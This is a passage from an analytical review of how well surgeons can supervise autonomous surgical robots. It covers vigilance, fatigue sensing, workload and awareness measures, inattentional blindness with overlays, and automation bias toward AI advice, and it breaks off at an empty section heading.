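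Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, then unexpectedly tested whether they recognised the logos on roadside billboards. People were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise them later, when the driving was partly automated. Some of their attention had shifted to things that didn't matter for the driving, rather than running out. A surgeon's attention could shift in the same way to a conversation or another screen, even within a single row of stitches.

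### Long operations and lost sleep

It is difficult to tell from hospital records how much surgeons' tiredness harms patients. Longer operations tend to have more complications, but they often take longer because the anatomy is difficult, the patient is very ill or something has already gone wrong.

Suppose that complications follow 5% of easy operations and 20% of difficult ones, and that tiredness makes no difference. If 10% of short operations and 60% of long ones are difficult, complications will follow 6.5% of the short operations and 14% of the long ones. Someone who compared these rates without accounting for difficulty would conclude that operating for longer more than doubles the risk. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar patients having the same procedure, but a patient's record may not show how badly scar tissue obscured the anatomy.

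The bias can also work in the other direction and hide the effect of tiredness, if hospitals give the longest operations to their best surgeons. Studies of night work have a similar weakness, because a surgeon who has been awake all night may postpone difficult operations and do only the easier ones. The surgeon's patients could then do as well as anyone else's, even if tiredness makes surgeons perform worse.

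On a simulator, researchers can keep the difficulty constant. In the Wayne State paper's experiment, surgeons used a virtual-reality robotic simulator for four hours without stopping. Several of their scores, including the one for collisions between instruments, improved during the first hour and then got worse. Practice probably caused the early improvement and may have hidden some tiredness. Four hours of exercises with no patient may also bore people in a way that a real operation wouldn't.

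The simulator evidence on sleep loss is mixed. In one experiment that the paper cites, urology residents who had been on call or slept too little worked more slowly and made more errors. Another found no statistically significant difference in robotic skill between tired and rested residents. Both tested trainees, who have had less practice than senior surgeons at working while tired.

More importantly for supervised autonomy, the surgeons and residents in these experiments were moving the instruments themselves. Someone who can still sew adequately after a bad night may be less able to monitor a robot doing it. Strayer and colleagues note that sleep loss makes people slower and less reliable on simple tests of vigilance, in which they wait for a signal and respond to it. A hospital can't assume that a surgeon who is fit to operate after a night on call is also fit to supervise.

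### Monitoring fatigue at the console

A console could warn surgeons that they are getting tired. The Wayne State system runs on a research version of the da Vinci and monitors three possible signs of fatigue without requiring the surgeon to wear anything:

- Instrument collisions. The software raises an alert if the tips of two instruments come close together while at least one is moving abruptly.
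- Blinking. A camera in the console's viewer films one of the surgeon's eyes, and the software counts blinks from changes in the image.
- Hand position. The software tracks the midpoint between the two hand controls and raises an alert if it drifts more than 5 cm from where it started. Surgeons normally recentre the controls with a pedal, so a large drift may mean that they are working in an awkward position.

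The researchers have shown only that the software detects these events. One of them sat at the console, changed their blinking, made the instruments collide and moved the controls to the edge of their range. The system issued the right alerts and gave none during normal use. Nobody in the test was tired, so the results don't show whether the alerts identify tired surgeons or come early enough to prevent errors. The researchers call for trials with real users and warn about false alarms.

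The blink count is also hard to interpret. People blink less when they concentrate on a screen, but the researchers say fatigue can also slow blinking before a burst of rapid blinks. A low rate could therefore mean that a surgeon is watching closely or struggling to stay awake.

A bigger problem for supervised autonomy is that two of the three signs depend on the surgeon's hands. While a robot sews by itself, the surgeon isn't moving the instruments or the hand controls, so their collisions and drift can't be used to assess the surgeon. The blink count still works, but only while the surgeon looks into the viewer. The researchers plan to use brain recordings to train software to recognise overload from other signals, but several of these, such as how smoothly the instruments move, also require the surgeon to be operating.

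### How a row of stitches differs from a clock

Supervising a surgical robot may be easier than watching Mackworth's clock, partly because STITCH would take only about 16 minutes to sew a row of six stitches. But detection in the larger driving experiment had fallen by the second ten-minute period, so a surgeon's attention could decline before the end of one row. The surgeon might recover between rows, since Mackworth's participants did better with breaks, but his break lasted half an hour and a surgeon may have only a few minutes before the next row.

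A surgeon also has more to look at than Mackworth's participants, who waited for a pointer to skip. The surgeon sees tissue stretch and thread tighten, and has to judge each stitch. But the simulated drives had a moving scene too, and drivers still missed more hazards as time went on, though the scenes were plain, with fog, a straight road and identical grey cars. A varied view could hold a surgeon's interest, but it could also give the surgeon more to check, and having more to check made the drivers less accurate. A robot that sews faster might be harder to supervise for the same reason.

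The surgeon has colleagues in the room, unlike the drivers in the simulators. An assistant or nurse may notice a bad stitch, or notice that the surgeon has stopped looking. The drivers in Utah stayed alert, but they had a passenger on every drive, so the study can't show whether the company helped. Colleagues may also distract the surgeon with questions, or look away because they assume the surgeon is watching.

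An occasional change of task might also help. Mishler and Chen added other tasks to a long simulated drive and found that a task unrelated to driving reduced the vigilance decrement. In surgery, the safest time for such a task would be between rows, while the robot is still.

Pausing the robot also lets the surgeon take a proper break. A five-minute break after every 16-minute row, including the last, would make the sewing take about 30% longer, and the patient would spend that extra time under anaesthetic. Breaks in conventional surgery rest the surgeon's hands and back as well as their attention, so even if those breaks clearly help, that wouldn't show how much a supervising surgeon would benefit. Two surgeons could take turns watching to avoid this delay, but the one taking over would know less about the stitches already in place and would need time to inspect them before the robot continued.

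## Measuring surgeons' awareness and workload

To find out whether breaks or changes of task help a supervising surgeon, researchers have to measure what the surgeon knows about the operation and how hard the surgeon is working. They have several established methods for this, but have mostly used them on surgeons who were operating. A method that works for those surgeons can give misleading results for one who is only watching.

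### How the measures work

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to interrupt the task and ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop a simulation, question the person and check the answers against the facts. They could ask a surgeon supervising a robot as it sews a row of stitches how many are in place, which one sits closest to the edge and what the robot will do next. The result doesn't depend on how aware the surgeon feels. But it covers only the moment of the interruption, and a surgeon who expects questions may watch more carefully than usual. The technique is also hard to use outside a simulator, because surgeons can't always pause a real operation to answer questions.

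The most common tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. The surgical version, SURG-TLX, keeps the first three ratings and replaces the others with task complexity, stress and distractions.

*Surgeons' display reduced mental effort and workload* (Moore, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) explains how to score workload. The surgeon compares the six sources of workload in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the more important one in each pair. The number of times the surgeon picks a source is its weight, from 0 to 5. The surgeon then rates each source on a 20-point scale, and the researchers multiply the rating by the weight. A source with a weight of 4 and a rating of 15 adds 60 points to the total. The highest possible total is 300, because the weights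 always add up to 15 and the highest rating is 20, though the paper gives it as 600.

Ratings are easy to collect, but a single score for a whole task can hide one frightening minute among 20 calm ones. Neither questionnaire has a rating for boredom, which could matter a great deal when someone is watching a robot.

Researchers can also give the surgeon a second task, such as pressing a pedal whenever a tone sounds. If the operation takes up most of the surgeon's attention, the response should be slower. But the tone takes attention away from the operation, and a slow response can come from drowsiness as well as concentration, as with the vibration test in the Utah driving study.

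Other methods measure the body's responses. The time between heartbeats normally varies a little, and this heart-rate variability tends to fall when mental effort rises. Physical exertion and emotion also affect the heart, and readings differ from person to person. *The impact of intraoperative optical coherence tomography on cognitive load* cites a study of two cardiac surgeons over 50 bypass operations, which found a clear difference between them. Researchers therefore do better to compare a surgeon's readings with that surgeon's own at other times.

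Eye trackers record where a person looks and how wide their pupils are. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but also in dim light. In *Measuring Situation Awareness of Surgeons in Laparoscopic Training* (2010), Tien, Atkins and colleagues tracked the eyes of four experts and four novices during a simulated gallbladder removal, while a second monitor showed the patient's vital signs. A tracker can show whether a surgeon glanced at that monitor, but not whether they took in the numbers.

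Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Activity at some frequencies changes with mental load or tiredness. The equipment takes time to set up, and both movement and other electrical devices disturb the signal. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) describes a cap for recording during real keyhole operations, with shielding against interference from surgical energy devices.

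An ideal measure would run continuously without disturbing the surgeon and respond only to workload. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review of these methods, reports that none meets all the criteria. *ECG-Only Cognitive Workload State Classification in Laparoscopic Training* notes that there is also no definitive physiological signal to check the others against. Researchers often test a new sensor by how well it predicts questionnaire scores, so a sensor that passes may miss the same things the questionnaire does.

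### Drilling with an automatic stop

These methods can give opposite results for the same operation, as they did in an experiment that psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig published in 2011. The experiment tested navigated control, a version of image-guided navigation, which shows the position of an instrument on the patient's scans during surgery. With navigated control, the surgeon still does the drilling, but the system stops the drill when it reaches the edge of an area marked beforehand as safe.

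Fourteen advanced medical students and recent graduates performed a simulated mastoidectomy, in which a surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear, close to the facial nerve, the membrane around the brain and a large vein called the sigmoid sinus. Sensors in the artificial skull detected most injuries to these structures. After two practice operations by hand, each participant operated once with the system and once without it, on different days, and half used the system first. In both test operations, the vein lay in a more exposed position than in the practice skulls.

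The researchers stopped the operation partway through and asked the participants how close the drill was to six structures, which steps were complete, what was particular about this patient's anatomy, and how much longer the operation would take. A tone sounded about every 90 seconds, and the participants responded with a foot pedal. The researchers also recorded heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, and collected NASA-TLX ratings at the end.

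| Measure | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Reported workload (0–20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Reported frustration (0–20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Average response to the tone | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Correct answers about anatomy, of 3 | 1.64 | 1.00 |

All three injuries were to the vein. With so few injuries, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all of them falling in the unassisted operations even if the system made no difference. The drilled bone provides better evidence that the system protected the patient. In *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012) scanned the same participants' work with a laser and compared it with a model result. On average, participants removed 1,793 mm³ too much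 bone without the system and 464 mm³ too much with it.

### Why the body and the questionnaire disagreed

Most physical signs suggested that the participants were under less strain with the system. Their heart rate was lower, and during the hardest part of the operation their blood pressure returned to its starting level, whereas it rose without the system. But their blood pressure was already higher before the unassisted operation began, perhaps because they knew that nothing would stop the drill. Heart-rate variability did not differ between the two conditions.

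The strain was probably lower because participants had less reason to fear injuring the patient. They still reported a higher workload, which the researchers attributed mainly to false stops. The drill often stopped because the camera had lost sight of it, not because it was near anything dangerous. Participants couldn't immediately tell which had happened, so they had to look up from the microscope and check the screen. These interruptions could also explain why they responded to the tone more slowly.

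Frustration was the only one of the six ratings that clearly differed on its own, rising by 8.6 points. Because the overall workload score is the average of the six, frustration accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 4.2-point rise in workload. The rest came from the other five ratings, which each rose by too little to be conclusive individually.

The evidence for a loss of awareness is weaker. Participants knew their distance from the structures as well with the system as without it, and their knowledge of the completed steps and the remaining time was not significantly worse. Only their answers about the anatomy were worse, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.1). In the team's second experiment, on learning, students who had practised with the system were later tested without it, and they answered these questions as well as students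 who had practised by hand.

Most of the mistakes concerned the membrane and the vein, which the system was protecting. Participants may have studied these less closely because the drill couldn't reach them, or checking the screen may have drawn their attention away from the bone. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and suggested that inexperience may have contributed.

The laser scans also showed that participants left more infected bone behind with the system (688 mm³) than without it (449 mm³), which could let the infection return. Luz and colleagues suspect that participants sometimes mistook a false stop for a real one and gave up drilling there too early. If so, they misunderstood what the machine was doing, but none of the four sets of awareness questions covered why the drill had stopped. A supervising surgeon would need to understand the robot as well as the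 anatomy, so an awareness test for supervisors should include questions about both.

However, the comparison has a flaw. An experienced surgeon had picked the best of the participants' own results as the model, without knowing how it was made, and it came from an operation with the system. One of the 14 assisted results was therefore presumably compared with itself, which makes the system look slightly more accurate than it was.

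### Do experienced surgeons react differently?

In a follow-up, seven experienced surgeons did the simulated operation with and without navigated control. Like the novices, they showed less physical strain with navigated control but took longer and reported a higher workload, so inexperience alone does not explain these effects. The surgeons also achieved better results with navigated control, whereas an expert had rated the novices' work about the same in both conditions. The researchers tested awareness again but named only the extra time and reported workload as costs. With seven participants, the researchers could easily have missed a loss of awareness as small as the novices'.

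A later experiment tested whether the automatic stop caused these drawbacks. Eighteen surgeons operated with navigated control, with a less automated system that gave the drill's distance from the protected structures, and with no navigation. The less automated system matched navigated control on safety and physical strain, and had smaller drawbacks for time, workload and awareness. Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, found a similar pattern across published studies. Systems that only provide information seem to shorten operations and reduce reported workload. Systems that intervene can lengthen operations and increase reported workload, but they seem to reduce physical effort.

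An autonomous robot intervenes far more than a drill that stops automatically, but it might not frustrate surgeons in the same way. The drill interrupted work that participants were doing with their own hands, whereas a surgeon who is only watching the robot sew may welcome a pause. Ratings from the navigation studies therefore can't predict how demanding surgeons will find supervision.

### Measurements at robotic consoles

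Teleoperation studies have tested many of the same measures with surgeons at a robotic console. Moore and colleagues compared how 32 surgeons performed with a da Vinci robot and with ordinary keyhole instruments. The surgeons had done an average of about 8 robotic operations and 384 keyhole ones. Each surgeon moved foam balls into a cup and threaded a rope through metal hoops.

On the robot, the surgeons dropped or knocked off fewer balls (0.5 on average instead of 1.1) and threaded the rope faster. Their SURG-TLX scores were lower, at 70 instead of 91 for the balls and 93 instead of 121 for the rope. But heart-rate variability did not differ significantly in either task, although Moore and colleagues claim in the abstract that a cardiovascular measure showed lower mental effort. They also lost the heart data of 12 surgeons because of poor signals. Intuitive, which makes the robot, funded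 the study, though Moore and colleagues report that it had no part in the design or analysis.

The eye-tracking result was the opposite of what they expected. In keyhole surgery, experts tend to keep their eyes on the target, while novices look back and forth between target and instrument. Surgeons using the robot shifted their gaze more than twice as often as with keyhole instruments, as novices do, even though they performed better. Moore and colleagues suggest that the robot made the tasks so easy that the surgeons no longer needed to fix their eyes on the target. Keeping the eyes on the target, a sign of skill in keyhole surgery, was therefore not a sign of skill with the robot.

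Researchers at Purdue and Indiana universities examined eye movements in more detail. Eight surgical trainees wore eye-tracking glasses during 15 sessions on a da Vinci simulator, completed 168 exercises between them and gave NASA-TLX ratings after each one. The most useful measure was gaze entropy, which describes how scattered a person's gaze is:

H = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the share of time that the person's gaze falls on a given point. Gaze divided equally among four points has an entropy of 2 bits, and gaze divided equally among eight has 3 bits. Gaze entropy rose with reported workload (correlation 0.51). Pupils were wider in the harder versions of the exercises, but pupil width did not correlate with reported workload across all the exercises.

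However, gaze entropy may partly reflect the layout of an exercise. It rose most in an exercise whose easy version had one ring to move along a rod and whose harder version had three rings and three rods. A trainee with more objects to look at will have a more scattered gaze even if the task is no more demanding.

The researchers also trained software to classify workload as high or low, and it was right 84.7% of the time. But they used only the 43 exercises with the highest ratings and the 43 with the lowest, leaving out the 82 in between, which a hospital would also need to classify. The trainees had also seen their score before they rated their workload, so a bad score could have made an exercise seem harder.

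Brain recordings can also show differences across many measurements that are too small to be useful at any one moment. In another simulator experiment, 20 people, mostly surgical residents, wore EEG headsets while software checked every video frame for errors such as dropped objects and colliding instruments. Twelve of 15 features of the brain signals differed significantly between frames with and without errors. But it took about 368,000 frames to establish these differences, which were at most about 0.06 standard deviations. That is too small for a hospital to use them to detect whether a surgeon is making an error at a given moment.

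### Can workload be too low?

*The Relationship Between Technical Skills, Cognitive Workload, and Errors* (2022) suggests that a lower workload isn't always better. Novice and expert surgeons performed a robotic dissection exercise while researchers estimated their mental load from their pupils, on a scale from 0 to 1. More skilful performance was associated with a lower load among novices but a higher load among experts. At the highest skill scores, the two groups had similar loads, at 0.47 for novices and 0.42 for experts.

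The researchers conclude that there is an optimal level of mental load for surgeons of all experience levels. Perhaps novices perform better when they are less overwhelmed, and experts when they are more engaged. But the study found only an association, so it can't show that raising an expert's load would improve their work. The researchers leave open whether keeping surgeons in an ideal range would reduce errors.

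Recent studies of automated assistance still mostly treat lower workload as an improvement. In Colan and colleagues' review, most of the studies that measured workload reported lower workload when a robot assisted, usually by moving the camera. A small exception is *AutoCam* (2025), a pilot study in which six people used an extra camera that positioned itself. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between this and other camera arrangements, though they tended to report more frustration with the autonomous camera.

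The closest recent result to supervised control comes from space robotics. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people controlled a robotic arm with a joystick or with a system that combined their gaze with supervisory control. On the NASA-TLX, they rated their workload at an average of 18.3 with the supervisory system and 32.5 with the joystick. They also finished faster with the supervisory system, and a simultaneous monitoring task slowed them down less on average. This is good evidence that the system freed some of their attention, but neither the ratings nor the speed measures whether they would have noticed the arm making a mistake.

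Other recent studies have used sensors during real operations rather than on simulators. Wei, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal physiological correlates of surgeon stress in live robot-assisted surgery*, monitored seven senior urologists during one robotic operation each. In a comparison of hip replacements, *Acetabular-only robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty is associated with lower surgeon stress index* found that both physical stress and reported workload were lower with a robot's help. Physical signs and self-reports don't always agree, though. In *Clinicians' Stress Levels During Soft Tissue Augmentation Using Autogenous Connective Tissue Grafts*, a pilot study of gum surgery, clinicians showed physical signs of stress while their reported anxiety stayed the same.

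### Why a relaxed surgeon may be a poor supervisor

Suppose two surgeons each supervise a robot sewing a row of stitches. One checks the depth of every bite, compares it with the plan and thinks about what could go wrong next. The other looked closely at the first two stitches, found them good and is now thinking about something else. The inattentive surgeon would probably report a lower workload, respond faster to a tone and have a calmer heartbeat, and so would seem to be in better condition on all three measures despite supervising less well.

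Low workload can mean that the robot and its display are easy to supervise, or that the surgeon has stopped supervising. Workload measurements alone can't distinguish between the two. High workload may likewise come from careful checking or from a confusing display. *Unraveling the Connection* (2025) proposes that a robot give more help when it detects high workload, but such a robot would give no extra help to a surgeon whose workload is low because they have stopped watching.

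Researchers would have to measure how well the surgeon supervises the robot to find out which kind of low workload they are seeing. They could count how many of the robot's mistakes the surgeon catches, and also pause the robot at unpredictable moments to ask the surgeon what it has just done and what it will do next. If workload falls while the surgeon catches just as many mistakes and answers just as well, the robot has become easier to supervise.

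A sensor tested on surgeons while they operate may also not work when they only watch a robot operate. Researchers usually check these sensors by making a manual task harder and seeing whether the signal changes. Some of that change may come from extra hand movement, which is missing when the surgeon only watches. The meaning of a signal can change too, as it did for gaze when surgeons switched from keyhole instruments to the robot.

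A measure that doesn't track workload in operating surgeons might still be useful for supervisors. In the study of eight trainees, the researchers estimated how much of the time the trainees' eyes were closed, a common sign of drowsiness. It was unrelated to workload, probably because the trainees were too busy to get drowsy. A surgeon who has watched a robot sew for an hour might get drowsy, and measuring eye closure could help detect it.

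Anaesthetists may be a better model for this research than operating surgeons, because they spend much of an operation monitoring a patient and must act quickly when something goes wrong. In *The influence of anaesthetists' experience on workload, performance and visual attention*, Schulz, Schneider and colleagues (2014) measured anaesthetists' performance, workload and gaze during simulated emergencies. A similar experiment with supervising surgeons would also need long stretches in which the robot makes no mistakes, because a low workload is hardest to interpret then.

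## Do surgeons notice when guidance is wrong?

A surgeon can be alert and have attention to spare, and still miss a robot's mistake because of what the screen shows. Some surgical displays draw outlines over the live picture to mark where an artery runs or where to cut, much as augmented dexterity would show the robot's plan. A display like this can contribute to three kinds of failure:

- The surgeon follows wrong advice. The display labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct, and the surgeon approves a clip on it.
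- The surgeon misses what the system did not flag. The software highlights poor stitches, so the surgeon doesn't inspect a shallow one that has no highlight.
- The surgeon fails to see something in plain view. While checking that the needle keeps to its planned line, the surgeon overlooks a swab at the edge of the picture. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

Following wrong advice and missing an error that the software didn't flag are both forms of automation bias, and more accurate software would give surgeons fewer opportunities to do either. Inattentional blindness can occur even when the display is correct, so it needs a different remedy.

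### What surgeons missed with an accurate overlay

In 2013, Dixon and colleagues published an experiment on image-guided navigation in which 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target point in a cadaver. Fifteen saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves on top of the camera picture, and the other 17 saw only the picture. The group with outlines came closer to the target, with a median error of 2.10 mm, compared with 4.13 mm for the other group.

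The cadaver also contained two things that the researchers had not mentioned, a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus. None of the 15 participants with the overlay noticed the nerve, compared with 7 of the 17 without it, according to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024). If the overlay had made no difference, the chance that all seven who noticed the nerve would be in the group without it would be about 0.6%. One of the 15 participants with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 7 of the 17 without it.

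The overlay guided these participants accurately to the target and gave them no information about the screw, so they were not deferring to wrong advice. They probably missed the screw because they were concentrating on the outlines and the target. The nerve is a less clear case. The overlay outlined the optic nerves, so someone who saw a neat outline could have assumed that the nerve was where it should be. But that assumption would not explain why they also missed the screw.

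The researchers asked participants four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only 4 of the 32 reported anything unusual. Some of the others may have seen the screw without finding it unusual, or may have said they saw it only because the question suggested it. Hults and colleagues add that anyone who spotted one of the two items had a reason to look for more, so the other item no longer fairly tested inattentional blindness. But both groups answered the same questions, so these weaknesses cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the difference between the groups.

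### Is the overlay to blame, or the mental load?

Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers, four of which tested whether overlays make people miss things during surgery. The table shows how many participants noticed each unexpected item.

| Task | Unexpected item | Without overlay | With overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a camera in a cadaver (2013) | Screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| | Optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
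| The same, with guidance on a second monitor for the group without an overlay (2014) | Screw | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| | Optic nerve | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Finding a bulging artery in a model head | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 with no guidance, 4 of 10 with a separate screen | 10 of 30 |
| Watching a video of an operation | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | 12 of 49 |
| | Suture in the centre | 22 of 24 | 44 of 49 |

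In the video experiment, 73 surgeons and residents watched part of a robotic kidney operation. The overlay made no significant difference to what they noticed, but mental load did. Of the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. About 90% of both groups saw the suture. The researchers suggest that overlays in the earlier experiments did harm by adding work, since participants had to keep a tracked probe in a camera's line of sight.

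The results from the model head fit this explanation. Participants with the scans on a separate screen missed the clip about as often as those with an overlay, even though nothing covered their view of the anatomy. Consulting the guidance may have taken attention away from the scene wherever it appeared. But each group had ten participants, all medical students or junior doctors. The video experiment had only about 25 people for each type of overlay, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the overlay itself.

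The video experiment is the closest of the four to supervised autonomy, because participants watched someone else operate. More than half missed the swab even when they had nothing else to do. A supervising surgeon who compares every stitch with the plan might miss such things more often. But a supervisor knows that the robot may place a bad stitch and watches for one, so missing it would not count as inattentional blindness under Hults and colleagues' definition. The experiments are more relevant to problems that the surgeon isn't looking for, such as bleeding away from the robot's instruments.

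Experience gives limited protection against missing unexpected objects. In one experiment, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. More than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Radiologists also miss medically important findings. In another experiment, 33 of 50 radiologists who were looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. Hults and colleagues also report that standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object, so a hospital couldn't use them to select surgeons who are less prone to this error.

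### When the advice itself is wrong

The evidence on following wrong advice comes mainly from doctors who read scans. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

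| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

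The comparison is between mammograms with right suggestions and mammograms with wrong ones, so some of the drop could have another cause, such as harder images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, avoids this problem because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In *AISIM*, by contrast, experience made no significant difference. Doctors had 3.8 times the odds of giving a diagnosis that matched the AI's when they could see its suggestions, even though all three of its top suggestions were wrong.

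Doctors can also make the same mistake as an AI without being influenced by it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant. The same may be true in surgery, since inflamed or scarred anatomy that leads to software errors may mislead the surgeon too. A surgeon who approves a clip on the wrong tube might have chosen the same tube without the robot.

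Researchers have paid less attention to surgeons missing what a system did not flag, but doctors reading scans also make this mistake. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. He considers the evidence on both kinds of automation bias preliminary because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses.

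AI advice can improve results overall even if it causes some new errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Leivaditis and colleagues cite an experiment in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee-ligament injury. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, which is about nine fewer errors per 100 judgements. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or between one and two per 100 judgements.

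It is hard to say how far these results apply to surgery. A radiologist grades a still image, while a surgeon has more ways to discover that the display is wrong, such as pulling tissue aside, rinsing away blood or tracing a tube to the organ it comes from before cutting. But checking takes time, and a robot may already be moving. Nearly one in three suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, a much higher rate than a hospital would accept from a surgical robot. Errors that frequent could have made the radiologists suspicious, so a surgeon who has never seen the display fail might be even more inclined to follow it.

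Supervised autonomy adds a difficulty that the radiologists did not have. If the robot uses the same software to find the cystic duct and to label it on the screen, a mistake will affect both the robot's movement and the label. The surgeon will see the robot moving as planned toward the tube labeled "cystic duct". This agreement would look reassuring, but it is not evidence that either the movement or the label is right.

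Leivaditis and colleagues describe a related experiment in which cardiac surgeons rated AI chatbots' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. The surgeons changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. The researchers concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. However, some of the change could be deference to the experts, and the surgeons were judging written answers rather than operating.

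### AI guidance during operations

Surgeons have started to use AI overlays while operating on patients. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of one during operations on tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Surgeons reach the gland through the nose by opening the sella, a small bony hollow with a carotid artery on either side. The software outlines the sella and, in later versions, the arteries.

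The team designed the display to limit over-reliance. It appears on a second monitor and stays off until someone presses a foot pedal. It shows outlines instead of filled shapes, to hide less of the anatomy. A second pedal adds a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%".

The system worked in six of eight operations (in the other two, the computer failed to start). In the first operation, the software wrongly extended the sella over a carotid artery, marking an area the surgeon must avoid as safe to open. The patient was not harmed. Surgeons normally also consult other navigation tools at the point where they used the overlay, so they had other ways to find the artery. Khan and colleagues checked the overlays partly by reviewing recordings, which can't show how quickly the surgeon recognised the error or whether a less experienced surgeon would have.

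The overlay could also mislead by leaving things out. In tests before the trial, the software found 88% of the area surgeons had marked as sella but only 14% of the area marked as carotid artery. The team retrained the software between operations, but in one patient it outlined only the centre of the bulge over the artery, and in a patient with two previous operations it was only partly correct. A surgeon who took the outline as the artery's full width would think the tissue just outside it was safe.

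Other groups are developing similar guidance for keyhole surgery. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* (Sonoda, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained on 73 gallbladder operations to highlight an "alert zone" where cutting could injure the bile duct. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, 20 participants watched videos of stomach operations with and without AI, and stopped each video when they were confident they had found a major artery. The main measure was how quickly they did so. Speed is useful when the software is right, but a wrong overlay might also make a surgeon confident sooner.

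Researchers do not seem to have published any experiments in which they deliberately gave surgeons wrong AI guidance during a keyhole operation, on video or in a simulator. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies the anatomy around the gallbladder, also found no controlled evidence that AI guidance prevents bile duct injuries. So both the benefit and the danger of these overlays for patients are still uncertain.

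### What incident reports can establish

When a patient is injured during an operation with AI-equipped navigation, the hospital or manufacturer may report it to a regulator. The report can document that the system was in use at the time, and it may describe a fault that engineers can look for in other machines. It usually can't establish that the guidance caused the injury. An investigator would first have to know what the display showed, whether it was wrong, whether the surgeon relied on it, and whether the surgeon would have acted differently without it.

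Two of the pituitary patients developed low sodium levels after surgery and needed treatment. The AI overlay was on during the first patient's operation, but the second patient's was one of the two operations in which the computer failed to start. Someone who read a report on only the first patient might have suspected the AI. The false outline over the carotid artery was probably the most worrying fault in the series, but it injured nobody and might never have been reported outside a trial.

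Counting reports doesn't solve this. If a manufacturer adds AI to its navigation system and reports of injury rise from 2 to 10 a year, while the number of operations using the system rises from 5,000 to 25,000, the rate is still 4 in 10,000. Publicity about the AI could also make people more likely to report injuries. And if surgeons choose the new system for their hardest cases, the rate would rise for reasons unrelated to the software.

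Recordings would make it easier to establish the cause of an injury. Khan and colleagues recorded the surgical video, the overlays and the operating room, so an investigator could have seen whether the overlay was on and correct just before an injury. The investigator would still have had to judge whether the surgeon believed it. The cause matters for prevention, because a surgeon who cuts an artery after trusting a false outline needs different help from one who misses the artery while studying a correct outline beside it.

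### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

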